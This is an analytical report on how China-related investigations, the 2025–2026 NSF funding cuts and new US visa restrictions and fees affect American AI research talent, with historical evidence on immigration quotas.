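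China probably lost more research in total than the United States, because more Chinese researchers worked with Americans than the reverse, 146,000 against 99,000 in 2018. Someone who wants to slow China down could count these losses as a success. But most of the affected work had no obvious military use, so losing it did not necessarily improve American security, and the scientists who moved to China took their skills with them.

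### A hundred AI researchers

Most elite Chinese AI researchers in the United States stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

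That is close to the long-run pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States. But the sample is small. If ten in 100 left for China, the true share among all such researchers could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Most of the people in the sample also already had jobs or good prospects in the United States, which made them less likely to leave than new students.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was a lead author of widely cited papers on language models. In 2023 Yang founded the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which has raised more than $1 billion and makes the Kimi models. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026)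 that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index.

A retention rate of 87% is therefore a poor measure of how much capability moved, because one founder can matter more than dozens of other researchers. But Yang's success also depended on Chinese investors, engineers and chips, much as Qian's had depended on the state and Soviet help. Sheehan and Zhuang do not attribute Yang's return to the investigations. China's AI industry had become a good place to build a company, and Yang might have gone back without them.

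The sample also leaves out everyone who had not reached the United States by 2019, including the growing number of Chinese graduates who never leave China. Flynn and colleagues studied the earlier decision of whether to go to the United States, using CVs that researchers had posted online. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and many chose other English-speaking countries instead. Those who did enrol became only 4% less likely to stay after graduating.

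## The American research funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

The funding cuts that followed President Trump's return to office in January 2025 have affected researchers of every background, unlike the investigations that began in 2018, which mostly affected scientists with ties to China. The most important agency for AI is the National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the main federal funders of university computer science.

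Accounts of the damage differ partly because people use the word "cut" for changes in four different things: existing grants, proposed budgets, appropriations and new awards. The administration has cancelled grants that NSF had already awarded and has proposed budgets for the agency less than half the usual size. Congress has rejected the first of those proposals and appropriated almost as much as before, but NSF has still made far fewer new awards.

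### Cancelled grants

NSF began to cancel grants in April 2025. The New York Times (2025) obtained an early list of more than 400 canceled grants. One had funded research on AI literacy by Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, who received no explanation and suspected that the grant was canceled because its summary contained the word "misinformation". By September, NSF had canceled more than 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, and a judge had declined to block the cancellations while a lawsuit continued, according to The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (2025).

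Computing lost relatively little. The *NSF Summary* by Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks federal grants, lists 85 cancelled grants worth $44.6 million in NSF's computer science directorate, about 5% of the directorate's yearly budget. STEM education lost 417 grants worth $322.7 million, more than half of the total value listed. The list covers only about 1,040 grants, so the final figure for computing may be higher. In *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director*, Brass (2026) estimates that outside education and social science, the cancellations affected about 2% of awards, and that NSF has restored perhaps a third of those.

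A few universities lost much more. NSF cancelled about 75% of Harvard's grants before a judge ruled in September 2025 that this was illegal. In April 2026 NSF put a hold on new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale, according to internal documents described in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026). Proposals from the four universities and their collaborators had waited an average of 91 days for final processing, which normally took ten. The White House denied acting against the four, and NSF lifted the hold on all but Princeton in late May. Also in April, NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, one of the leading universities for AI, over alleged foreign funding. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that the researchers said they had received no foreign funding. Suspensions don't appear in the public grant records, so there may be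 others.

### Budgets and new awards

The American fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

| NSF | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $10.2 billion (Biden) | $3.9 billion (Trump) |
| Appropriation by Congress | $9.06 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Money committed to grants and other awards | $8.17 billion | $6.3 billion by 17 September |
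| New awards | about 8,650 | about 6,200 by 17 September |

The White House's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NSF's total resources by 55% from their 2024 level, according to NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table*. Congress cut NSF's appropriation by only 3%. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $3.96 billion, almost the same as its 2026 request, plus $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. Brass reports that NSF expected that budget to reduce the share of research proposals it could fund from 18% to 7%.

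The number of new NSF awards fell even though the agency's appropriation held steady. Agarwal (2026) calculated in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* that NSF made an average of about 11,380 new awards a year from 2021 to 2024. In fiscal 2025 it made 8,650, which was 24% below that average and the fewest since 1985. The latest count for fiscal 2026, reported by Quinn (2026) in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, is 46% below the 2021–2024 average. That count stops 13 days before the fiscal year ended, but a co-founder of Grant Witness told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making awards.

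The year was NSF's worst in four decades, but not nearly as bad as 1973, when NSF made about 1,700 awards in total. Counts from earlier in the year had looked worse, and in June *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026) compared the year's course with that of 1973. NSF then made more than half of the year's awards after early July.

### Why awards fell when the budget did not

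One reason is that NSF used to pay many grants in yearly instalments but now pays much more of the money at the start. Suppose an agency has $300 million a year and makes 1,000 three-year grants annually, each costing $100,000 a year. It spends a third of its budget on new grants and two thirds on earlier ones. If it starts to pay for each new grant in full while it still owes instalments on the old ones, it can afford only 333 new grants in the first year and 667 in the second. From the third year on, it can make 1,000 a year again. In total, the change leads to 1,000 fewer grants, all in the first two years.

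This explains much of the fall in fiscal 2025. NSF committed about as much money as it had in 2024, according to Briefly's summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*. But Ross found that the full budgets of the newly awarded projects came to about $6 billion, a drop of more than 25%. The rest of the money went to projects that NSF had already approved. If NSF completes the change and its budget holds, this part of the loss should end by itself.

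In fiscal 2026 NSF also spent less. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget. (The Brennan Center, a policy institute, also gives a figure of $1.4 billion, but for grants from NSF and the National Institutes of Health that were still frozen or cancelled at the start of 2026.) *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the White House set aside about $1 billion of NSF's money for a new programme called Grand Research Challenges. Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026) notes that NSF has until September 2027 to spend its 2026 appropriation, so scientists may still receive the money, though later and for different work.

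Delays added to the shortfall. The government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, the White House released NSF's budget late, and the agency has not replaced the many staff who left. An NSF spokesman told Physics Today that longer and larger awards would reduce paperwork for researchers. That could justify fewer awards but doesn't explain why NSF had committed $1.8 billion less than at the same point a year earlier. Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that total funding was "very commensurate" with previous years. Agarwal's figures for early July show that NSF had committed $2.2 billion, compared with $2.7 billion a year earlier and an average of $3.4 billion before that.

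### Computing and AI

NSF's computer science directorate had made 474 awards by 5 July 2026, 43% fewer than its average of 838 by that date from 2021 to 2024. Awards across NSF had fallen by 63%. The summer rush of awards probably narrowed both gaps.

The computing directorate's budget fell less than its awards did. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's spending plan for 2026 with its spending in 2024. Congress gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in both years, but the six directorates for traditional research fields, including computing, lost a combined 16%. Each lost more than the 5% limit Congress had set. Widder gives losses of 17% to 40% for engineering, geosciences, biology and the social sciences, which leaves smaller losses for computing and the physical sciences, so computing probably lost between 5% and 17%.

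The White House has protected spending labelled as AI. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $655 million for AI, compared with $636 million in 2024. Because almost everything else would shrink, AI's share of NSF's budget would rise from about 7% to about 17%.

But less of that money would go to computer scientists. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the 2026 request with the same total, shows the computing directorate's share falling from $342 million to $285 million, while biology's rises from $20 million to $50 million and the geosciences' from $2 million to $24 million. Most of the new money would therefore help other scientists use AI, which may be good for biology but would train fewer people to build AI systems.

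Other computer science would fare much worse than AI. Brass calculates that the 2027 request would cut the whole computing directorate from $0.9 billion to $0.3 billion. If the directorate's AI spending stayed at $285 million, almost nothing would be left for subjects such as computer systems, security and theory. NSF warns that its categories overlap, so somewhat more might be left for these subjects. AI depends on some of them, especially research into making computers run large programs faster.

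### Towards AI and away from universities

The administration wants to spend more on AI while sending less of its research money through universities. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced $5 billion for the use of AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so at least some of it will replace funding for other research. It will pay for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up discovery with AI. The 2027 budget proposes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Energy Department's laboratories, according to Hansen of the trade publication MeriTalk, and would cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion.

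NSF's technology and partnerships directorate was the only one of these research directorates to gain money, with its budget rising 46% from 2024 to 2026. By law, 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses, whereas about 80% of NSF's money overall goes to colleges and universities. The directorate runs a new $1.5 billion programme called X-Labs, which will pay independent teams $10 million to $50 million a year each through contracts with milestones instead of ordinary grants. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* reports that NSF sources suspected the agency had cut existing programmes by up to 30% to free money for X-Labs. In an internal memo, NSF instructed staff not to tell researchers about the cuts.

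Two other measures could matter more in the long run. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that a July directive gives individual scientists priority over universities for $200 billion a year in federal research funding, though nobody yet knows how it would work. A proposed rule would let political appointees choose which proposals receive money.

The administration argues that the old system had become wasteful and too cautious. Kratsios told Congress that there had been a "real decline" in groundbreaking proposals and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. A White House spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the government would stop paying for "politicized research" and fund the "best science" to keep the United States dominant.

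Part of this criticism is reasonable. Expert panels do tend to prefer safe projects, and neural networks were unfashionable with most of the field for decades. Large, independent teams may also suit AI research, which needs expensive computers and full-time engineers. But Canada kept neural network research alive with small grants that had few conditions, whereas the new programmes concentrate money on goals that officials have chosen. The argument about timid science also doesn't explain why grants were cancelled because of their subject matter.

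Independent teams also train fewer students. The astronomer Marcel Agüeros told Zhang that most of an ordinary NSF grant pays junior researchers. NSF did award a record 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before. These let students choose their university and subject, and partly offset the loss of grants. But the agency expects to award only 1,500 in 2027, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

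### Evidence on who is leaving

Surveys show a great deal of alarm among American scientists, but there is much less evidence of how many have left, and almost none of it concerns AI.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* poll, 2025 | Intentions | No separate result |
| Survey of early-career biomedical scientists | Intentions, compared with remembered ones | Nothing |
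| Physics doctorates awarded in 2025 | Moves | Nothing directly |
| Doctoral admissions | Students admitted | No separate result |

In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked its readers whether they were considering leaving the United States because of the disruption to science. Three quarters of the roughly 1,600 who replied said yes. This is weak evidence about scientists in general, since worried readers had more reason to answer, and they could say they were considering a move without committing to one.

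Pierre Azoulay and colleagues surveyed early-career biomedical scientists for a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. According to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), these scientists were about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would stay in the United States than they remembered being six months earlier. The survey covered a better-defined group than the *Nature* poll, and asking how views have changed is more informative than asking only about current mood. But people who are upset now may overestimate how settled they were before.

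People who earned American physics doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years, according to the American Institute of Physics. Funding cuts may not be the main reason, because many of these graduates are foreign citizens, who also faced tighter visa rules that year. Some physicists go on to work in AI, but the figures do not show whether those who left did.

Universities also reportedly admitted about 15% fewer doctoral students. This can reduce the number of researchers even if nobody emigrates, but the harm would be modest if the fall lasted only a year. The cause is again uncertain. Universities that told Agarwal about smaller intakes blamed delayed grants and said their own emergency funds were running out, but some foreign students may have stayed away because of the visa rules.

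The best figures on AI come from Stanford HAI and show a steep fall in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. They count arrivals, not departures, and the decline began in 2017, long before the cuts. They also include people in companies, whose jobs did not depend on NSF. The figures are consistent with the United States having become less attractive to AI researchers, but they provide little evidence about whether grant cuts caused anyone to leave.

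Some good researchers have left. A university official told Agarwal that the institution had lost "outstanding faculty to European institutions and industry". A professor who joins an American company stops training students but still adds to the country's AI capability, while the United States loses both the teaching and the research of one who moves to Europe.

### Terence Tao and the mathematics institute

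Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), is the best-known scientist to have lost a grant. At the end of July 2025, the government suspended about 300 NSF grants to UCLA, worth $108 million, after accusing the university of tolerating antisemitism. The suspended grants included Tao's and one that supported the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, where he helps to run special projects. Less than two weeks later, a judge ordered NSF to restore the grants.

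The suspension barely affected Tao's own ability to work, since he had a permanent post and could have found another almost anywhere. The institute was in more danger because it had only enough money for a few months, and Tao spent time that summer looking for private donors. He said he had never seriously thought of leaving the United States before, but might have to if things grew worse.

The institute has contributed to AI research, though Tao is not an AI researcher in the usual sense. In July 2012 it held a summer school on deep learning for graduate students, with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among the teachers. Three months later Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest. Before that win, a company would have had little reason to pay for such a course.

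The loss of new grants to lesser-known mathematicians may matter more than a famous mathematician's threat to leave, though the threat attracts more attention. Zhang found that NSF's awards in mathematics in 2026 were more than 30% below their recent average. A court can't restore a grant that NSF never made, and a young mathematician who doesn't win a first grant may never support a doctoral student.

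### What earlier cuts suggest about later effects

The best evidence for estimating the effect on publications comes from Babina and colleagues, who found that researchers published about 15% fewer papers after their field lost at least 40% of its federal money. Computing probably lost 5% to 17% of its funding in 2026, which would reduce papers by at most 2% to 6% if the effect is proportional. The 2027 request would cut the computing directorate by about two thirds. That exceeds the study's 40% threshold, so a drop of 15% or more in papers would be plausible if Congress approved the request.

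These estimates could easily be wrong. The 15% comes from biomedical papers, and computer scientists need less equipment and can more easily get money from companies. On the other hand, Babina and colleagues studied cuts that hit some fields and spared others. Private funders replaced part of the lost money, but they may not be able to when every field needs help at once. The count of papers also leaves out students whom departments never admit.

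The number of new companies may fall by more, as it did in the same study. But investors are now so eager to fund AI that fewer founders may need a grant to get started.

Tham and colleagues found that delays can also drive junior staff out of laboratories that depend on a single grant, even when the money eventually arrives. One university told Agarwal that its successful NSF proposals now took 395 days from submission to award, whereas NSF has traditionally aimed to decide within about six months. Another university described a researcher who had been promised two grants in spring 2025, never received them, and had to lay off a senior postdoctoral researcher and a full-time assistant.

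Most of the damage would take years to appear, because the doctoral students universities turn away now would not have graduated until the 2030s. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied changes in federal research budgets since the Second World War and found that civilian research spending raised productivity across the economy, but only after many years. The strength of American AI in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the cuts are harmless.

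### What companies still draw from universities

Companies depend on universities for some of their methods and most of their researchers. Shrinking university research could therefore weaken the United States' lead in AI, even though companies make nearly all the leading models and the largest ones spend far more on AI than NSF does.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton worked out much of the theory at the University of Massachusetts from the late 1970s, with money from the Air Force and NSF. The method had few commercial uses for decades, but developers now use it to make language models better at reasoning and following instructions. John Schulman developed an important version of it as a doctoral student at Berkeley, then helped found OpenAI, where he improved that version into the algorithm the company used to train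 ChatGPT.

Universities can also produce ideas that companies use almost immediately. Language models rely on a step called attention, which compares every word or word fragment in a text with every other. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, noticed that chips spent much of this step moving data in and out of memory. Their program, FlashAttention, handles the comparisons in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, so it never has to store the full table of comparisons. It gives the same answer in much less time. NSF helped fund FlashAttention, which developers around the world quickly adopted. NSF also helped fund the Berkeley laboratory that created Ray, a program that spreads work across many computers, which OpenAI has used to train its largest models. Both projects came out of research on computer systems, which the 2027 request would leave with very little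 money.

Companies might well have made these advances without universities. In 2021, Google researchers published a way to save memory in attention that used some of the same ideas as FlashAttention. Google also invented the transformer, and OpenAI did much of the work showing how well such models improve with size. The frontier labs have more computing power than any university and can test ideas at full scale. If universities stopped producing methods, the labs would probably keep making progress, though they would miss some ideas and find others later.

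Published methods also give one country little advantage over another. Chinese developers could use FlashAttention as soon as Americans could, so a cut that leads to fewer such papers slows developers in every country. The loss of trained people matters more to a country's relative position, because most people who earn doctorates in the United States stay there to work.

The labs would find it much harder to replace universities in training researchers. They run internships and residencies, and they hire some talented people without doctorates. But few companies will spend five or six years teaching someone who can leave for a competitor. They rely on universities for that, and universities pay the students partly with federal grants. A company that can't find enough American graduates can look abroad, but those recruits will need visas.

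## American visa restrictions of 2025 and 2026

Foreign researchers usually enter American AI as students. A doctoral student typically arrives on an F-1 student visa. After graduating, the student can work in the same field for up to 12 months under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can add another 24 months, as *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) explains. An employer can then apply for an H-1B, the main temporary work visa for skilled staff. It lasts three years and can normally be renewed for another three.

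The employer may also sponsor the worker for permanent residence, known as a green card. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of each year's employment-based green cards, so Indians often wait more than a decade and Chinese applicants several years. They can usually keep renewing the H-1B while they wait.

Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, but universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from that cap. The government holds a lottery because companies want far more visas than it offers. In March 2025 it selected 120,141 of about 344,000 eligible registrations, or 35%. It selects more than 85,000 because some selected registrations never lead to a visa. At those odds, a graduate who can enter three lotteries while working on OPT has about a 72% chance of winning at least one, compared with 35% for a graduate who can enter only once.

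The main restrictions act at different points on this route.

| Measure | Where it acts | Whom it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | Visa application | Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to certain institutions | In force |
| Travel restrictions | Visa application | Citizens of dozens of countries | In force |
| Four-year limit on stays | During study | Students and exchange researchers | Struck down in November |
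| OPT fee of $70,000, then $30,000 | Work during or after study | Universities that recommend students for OPT | Proposed |
| Lottery weighted by wage | H-1B selection | Companies, especially those that pay less | Used in 2026 |
| $100,000 payment | H-1B petition | Companies and universities that hire from abroad | Suspended |
| $103,265 fee | H-1B petition | Companies subject to the cap | Proposed |

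### The $100,000 payment

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers paid $100,000. The usual fees were $2,000 to $5,000 (Jacob, 2026, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*). At first the payment seemed to apply to almost everyone: according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025), it covered any new petition filed from 21 September, including those from the next lottery.

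A month later, immigration officials limited the proclamation to workers outside the United States. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* notes that this removed a major obstacle for foreign students, who commonly switch to an H-1B without leaving the country. Renewals were also exempt. The proclamation, the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), also allowed exemptions for individuals and for all the foreign workers at a company.

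Jacob reports that by September 2026 employers had made the payment for just over 700 petitions, a total of little more than $70 million. That is very few compared with 85,000 new visas a year, but it does not show how many hires the payment prevented. Some employers must have hired people already in the United States instead, and others may have waited for the courts to rule.

Courts disagreed about whether the $100,000 payment for new H-1B visas was legal. In December 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, upheld it as part of the president's broad power to restrict entry. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reported that in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it. Sorokin considered it a tax that the administration had no authority to impose. In July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling while the government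 appealed (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

Trump nevertheless extended the payment in September 2026 for another year. Less than two weeks later, a judge in a third case blocked it on procedural grounds, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suspended it while the litigation continued. As of early December 2026, employers do not have to pay it, but a higher court could revive it.

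### A replacement that would reach different employers

In August 2026 the administration proposed a permanent fee that does not rely on the president's power over entry. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, including those for people with advanced American degrees. DHS justifies the amount as a contribution to the cost of the whole immigration system, including work done by three other departments. AIP expects legal challenges, because the law allows fees to recover the cost of processing applications and DHS has never interpreted the law so broadly.

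The two charges would affect AI in nearly opposite ways. Under the proclamation, an AI company could hire a new Stanford graduate on a student visa without paying the charge, while a university bringing a mathematician from Zurich on an H-1B had to pay $100,000. Under the proposed rule, the university would pay nothing because it is exempt from the H-1B cap, but the company would owe $103,265 for the Stanford graduate. The proposed fee is therefore the more serious threat to AI companies, which recruit heavily from American universities.

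A third change, already in effect, has attracted less attention. Before 2026, every registration in the lottery had the same chance of selection. DHS now gives each registration one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for the same job in the same area. DHS estimated that this would cut the chance of selection to about 15% at the lowest wage level and raise it to about 61% at the highest. Frontier labs pay enough to benefit, but start-ups that pay partly in shares may not benefit, because only guaranteed wages count.

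### Students and their first jobs

DHS also tried to limit how long students could stay. Since 1979 the United States has mostly admitted them for as long as they remain students. Under a rule issued in July 2026, most students and exchange researchers would have had to apply for an extension after four years. Computing doctorates usually take longer than that, so most foreign doctoral students in the field would have needed an extension. *Policy primer* (Milliken, 2026) adds that graduate students could not have changed programmes or moved to another university. They therefore could not have followed a supervisor who took a job elsewhere.

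Judge Dennis Saylor temporarily blocked the rule in September, just before it was due to take effect, and struck it down in mid-November. He found it arbitrary and beyond the powers Congress had given DHS, according to Rahman in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*.

The proposed charge on post-study work could do more harm, because it would apply just as graduates enter the American workforce. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. Universities would have to pay before recommending a student, but would presumably try to recover the money from the student or employer. If both proposals took effect, the new fees for a STEM graduate who used all three years of OPT and then moved to an H-1B at a company would total $203,265.

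DHS argues that OPT has become a source of cheap labour and that the fee would make universities more selective. It points to more than 10,000 participants working for "highly suspect employers", some of which had registered private homes as workplaces for hundreds of students. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes the fee, replies that these are only about 3% of participants and that DHS could bar suspect employers instead (*DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, agrees that there is fraud but calls the fee a tax on the honest majority (Shen, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, 2026).

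The two sides also disagree about how much OPT matters. DHS says only about 20% of foreign students took part in 2024, but that figure includes students who were years from graduating. Participation among foreign students who graduate is more relevant, and the Institute for Progress finds that 64% of STEM graduates and 67% of doctoral graduates use OPT.

Forecasts of the fee's effect are much less reliable. The think tank cites a model that implies a 23% to 99% fall in participation, a range too wide to be very useful. In its own survey, students said they would be 40% to 80% less likely to try to stay in the United States, though they had reason to exaggerate. DHS assumes that the fee would not reduce enrolment, which is harder to believe than either estimate.

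### Why the same fee weighs differently on different employers

A flat fee hardly matters to an employer that pays its staff millions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries. The start-up salary below is an illustration, and the postdoctoral figure is the National Institutes of Health's 2025 minimum for new fellows.

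| Employee | Yearly pay | $100,000 as a share of one year's pay | As a share of three years' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee, average share award alone | $1,500,000 | 7% | 2% |
| Start-up engineer | $170,000 | 59% | 20% |
| New postdoctoral fellow | $62,232 | 161% | 54% |

A frontier lab would readily pay the $100,000 fee for a researcher it wanted. A start-up with $2 million from its first investors would spend 5% of it on the fee to hire one engineer, and might lose the money if the engineer left after a year. Few university laboratories could afford the fee, which is more than a fellow's yearly salary. Most can instead use the J-1 exchange visa, which was never subject to the fee, but that visa is temporary and some holders must go home for two years before they can get an H-1B.

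The O-1A visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", is a better option for eminent researchers. It has no cap or lottery, and neither H-1B charge applies. Applicants without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include influential publications, reviewing other people's work and a high salary. A researcher with several well-cited conference papers and an offer from a frontier lab can often qualify. Such researchers may also apply for a green card without an employer's sponsorship, but those born in India or China still face queues.

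The O-1A is hard to get for talented people who are not yet known, such as a good engineer with no publications or a student whose best work is still ahead. Canadians and Mexicans can use a separate visa under their countries' trade agreement with the United States. Large companies can also employ someone at a foreign office for a year and then transfer them to the United States on another visa, but a small start-up with no foreign office can't.

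So the fees would probably favour the frontier labs over their smaller American competitors. That might leave American AI capability largely intact for a few years but make it harder for new companies to challenge the leaders. But another measure could affect the largest employers more. Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits* reported that in September 2026 the administration ordered agencies to scrutinise companies that use H-1B visas after laying off American workers. Google, Meta and Microsoft have all made large layoffs in recent years.

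### Applications and enrolments

New foreign enrolment at American universities fell by 17% in the 2025–26 academic year, and foreign graduate enrolment fell by 12%, according to the Association of American Universities' *Policy actions against international students* (2026). These figures cover all subjects. The Institute of International Education's autumn survey of universities found that the total number of foreign students fell by only about 1%, partly because more graduates stayed on for Optional Practical Training (OPT).

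Computing seems to have done worse than most subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from most American colleges, found that graduate enrolment in computer science fell by about one seventh in autumn 2025. That figure includes American students, but foreigners make up most of the field's graduate students, particularly in master's programmes. Many of them come from India, and arrivals of Indian students in August 2025 were more than 40% lower than a year earlier.

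The H-1B payment can't have caused those falls, because Trump announced it after the autumn term had begun. The government had paused new student visa interviews for several weeks in May and June 2025, and had revoked the status of thousands of students that spring. The poor job market for new programmers probably discouraged some applicants too. Figures for autumn 2026 would be a better test of the payment's effect, though they would also reflect the travel restrictions and the checks on applicants' social media.

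The administration says H-1B registrations by outsourcing companies fell by 92% after the payment took effect, according to WBAP's *H-1B Outsourcing Registrations Take A 92% Hit* (2026). These firms supply computer staff to other companies, often for routine work. If the figure is right, AI companies might now win many of the visas these firms had been using. But the weighted lottery, which also works against lower-paid jobs, began in the same season, so the payment may not explain the whole drop.

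### Foreign-born staff at the frontier labs

The frontier labs do not publish their employees' countries of birth, but the available evidence suggests they depend heavily on immigrants. Six of the eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were born outside the United States. The first 11 recruits Meta named to its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The New York Times. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours immigration, found that 28 of 43 leading American AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder.

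These groups are small and prominent, so their proportions may not hold for a whole laboratory. The proportions are plausible, however, because about two thirds of technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad.

Many senior researchers born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, so they don't need visas and none of the new fees would apply to them. The restrictions mostly threaten the next generation of staff, much as cuts to doctoral admissions do.

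People still waiting for a green card are in a weaker position. In April 2025 the government refused one to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had worked on its GPT-4.5 model and had lived in the United States for 12 years. OpenAI said there might have been a problem with the paperwork, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with the new policies. Chen planned to keep working from Vancouver, which shows that an American company can keep a researcher who leaves the country.

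### Do visa limits protect American workers?

The administration defends the restrictions by arguing that employers have used H-1B visas to replace Americans, hold down wages and avoid hiring new graduates, and that the programme threatens national security, according to a summary of the proclamation from NAFSA, the association of international educators. Some members of Congress want to go further. Business Standard's *H-1B visa cap* (2026) reported that Representative Nick LaLota called for a cap below 85,000 in late 2026.

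Evidence supports the complaint about wages. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the trade unions, found that employers had assigned 60% of H-1B jobs in 2019 to wage levels below the local median for the occupation. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales built an economic model of the 1990s technology boom and estimated that without immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. They also estimated that immigration benefited consumers and technology companies.

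The H-1B lotteries provide more direct evidence, because chance decides which companies get their workers. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared winners and losers in two early lotteries and found that extra H-1B workers largely displaced other employees at the same company and did not noticeably increase its patents. Parag Mahajan and colleagues studied the much larger lottery of 2007 and found no overall displacement of American graduates. Companies that won visas grew more and were more likely to survive, especially small companies with many skilled employees. The 2007 study is probably the better guide to AI start-ups, because the early lotteries covered only companies that had applied as the cap was filling up.

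Even where a visa does displace an American, refusing it may not create an American job. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Britta Glennon, 2024) examines American multinational companies after the annual cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers expanded their foreign offices more than similar companies that had not. The paper also uses later visa lotteries, in which some companies lost more applications than others by chance. On average, a company hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa it failed to get, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Most of the growth was in Canada, India and China.

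The leading AI companies resemble the second group. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices abroad, and their staff mainly use computers in data centres that may be anywhere. If they moved researchers to London or Toronto, the United States would still control the resulting models, but it would lose the researchers' taxes and teaching, and any start-ups they might have founded. The shift might be smaller than Glennon's figures imply, because labs may want their most secret work done in one place and the O-1A lets them bring in many of the people they want most.

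The security argument is the weakest of the administration's reasons for a fee. A foreign government that wanted to place a spy in an American laboratory could easily pay $100,000, and the fee does not help identify spies. Linwei Ding's theft of chip secrets from Google shows that the danger is real, but background checks and better protection of files address it more directly.

### Invention after the quotas of the 1920s

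Wages and jobs adjust within a few years, but the effect of immigration limits on invention can take decades to appear. Petra Moser and Shmuel San examined the longest American case in *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (2020). In 1921 and 1924 Congress set immigration quotas by nationality, mainly to keep out poor workers from southern and eastern Europe. The 1924 law limited each nationality to 2% of its number in the 1890 census, taken before most of those immigrants had arrived.

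The quotas kept out many scientists, though they did not target them. Moser and San used biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists to trace when those born abroad had arrived. They estimated that the country lost more than 1,100 scientists from southern and eastern Europe in the three decades after the quotas. After 1924, American scientists produced about two thirds fewer additional patents in the fields where such immigrants had worked before the quotas, compared with other fields. The decline included inventions by people born in the United States and lasted into the 1960s.

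The opposite happened when Jewish chemists arrived from Germany in the 1930s. Together, the two studies make it more likely that immigrants lead other people to invent more, at least where companies can expand.

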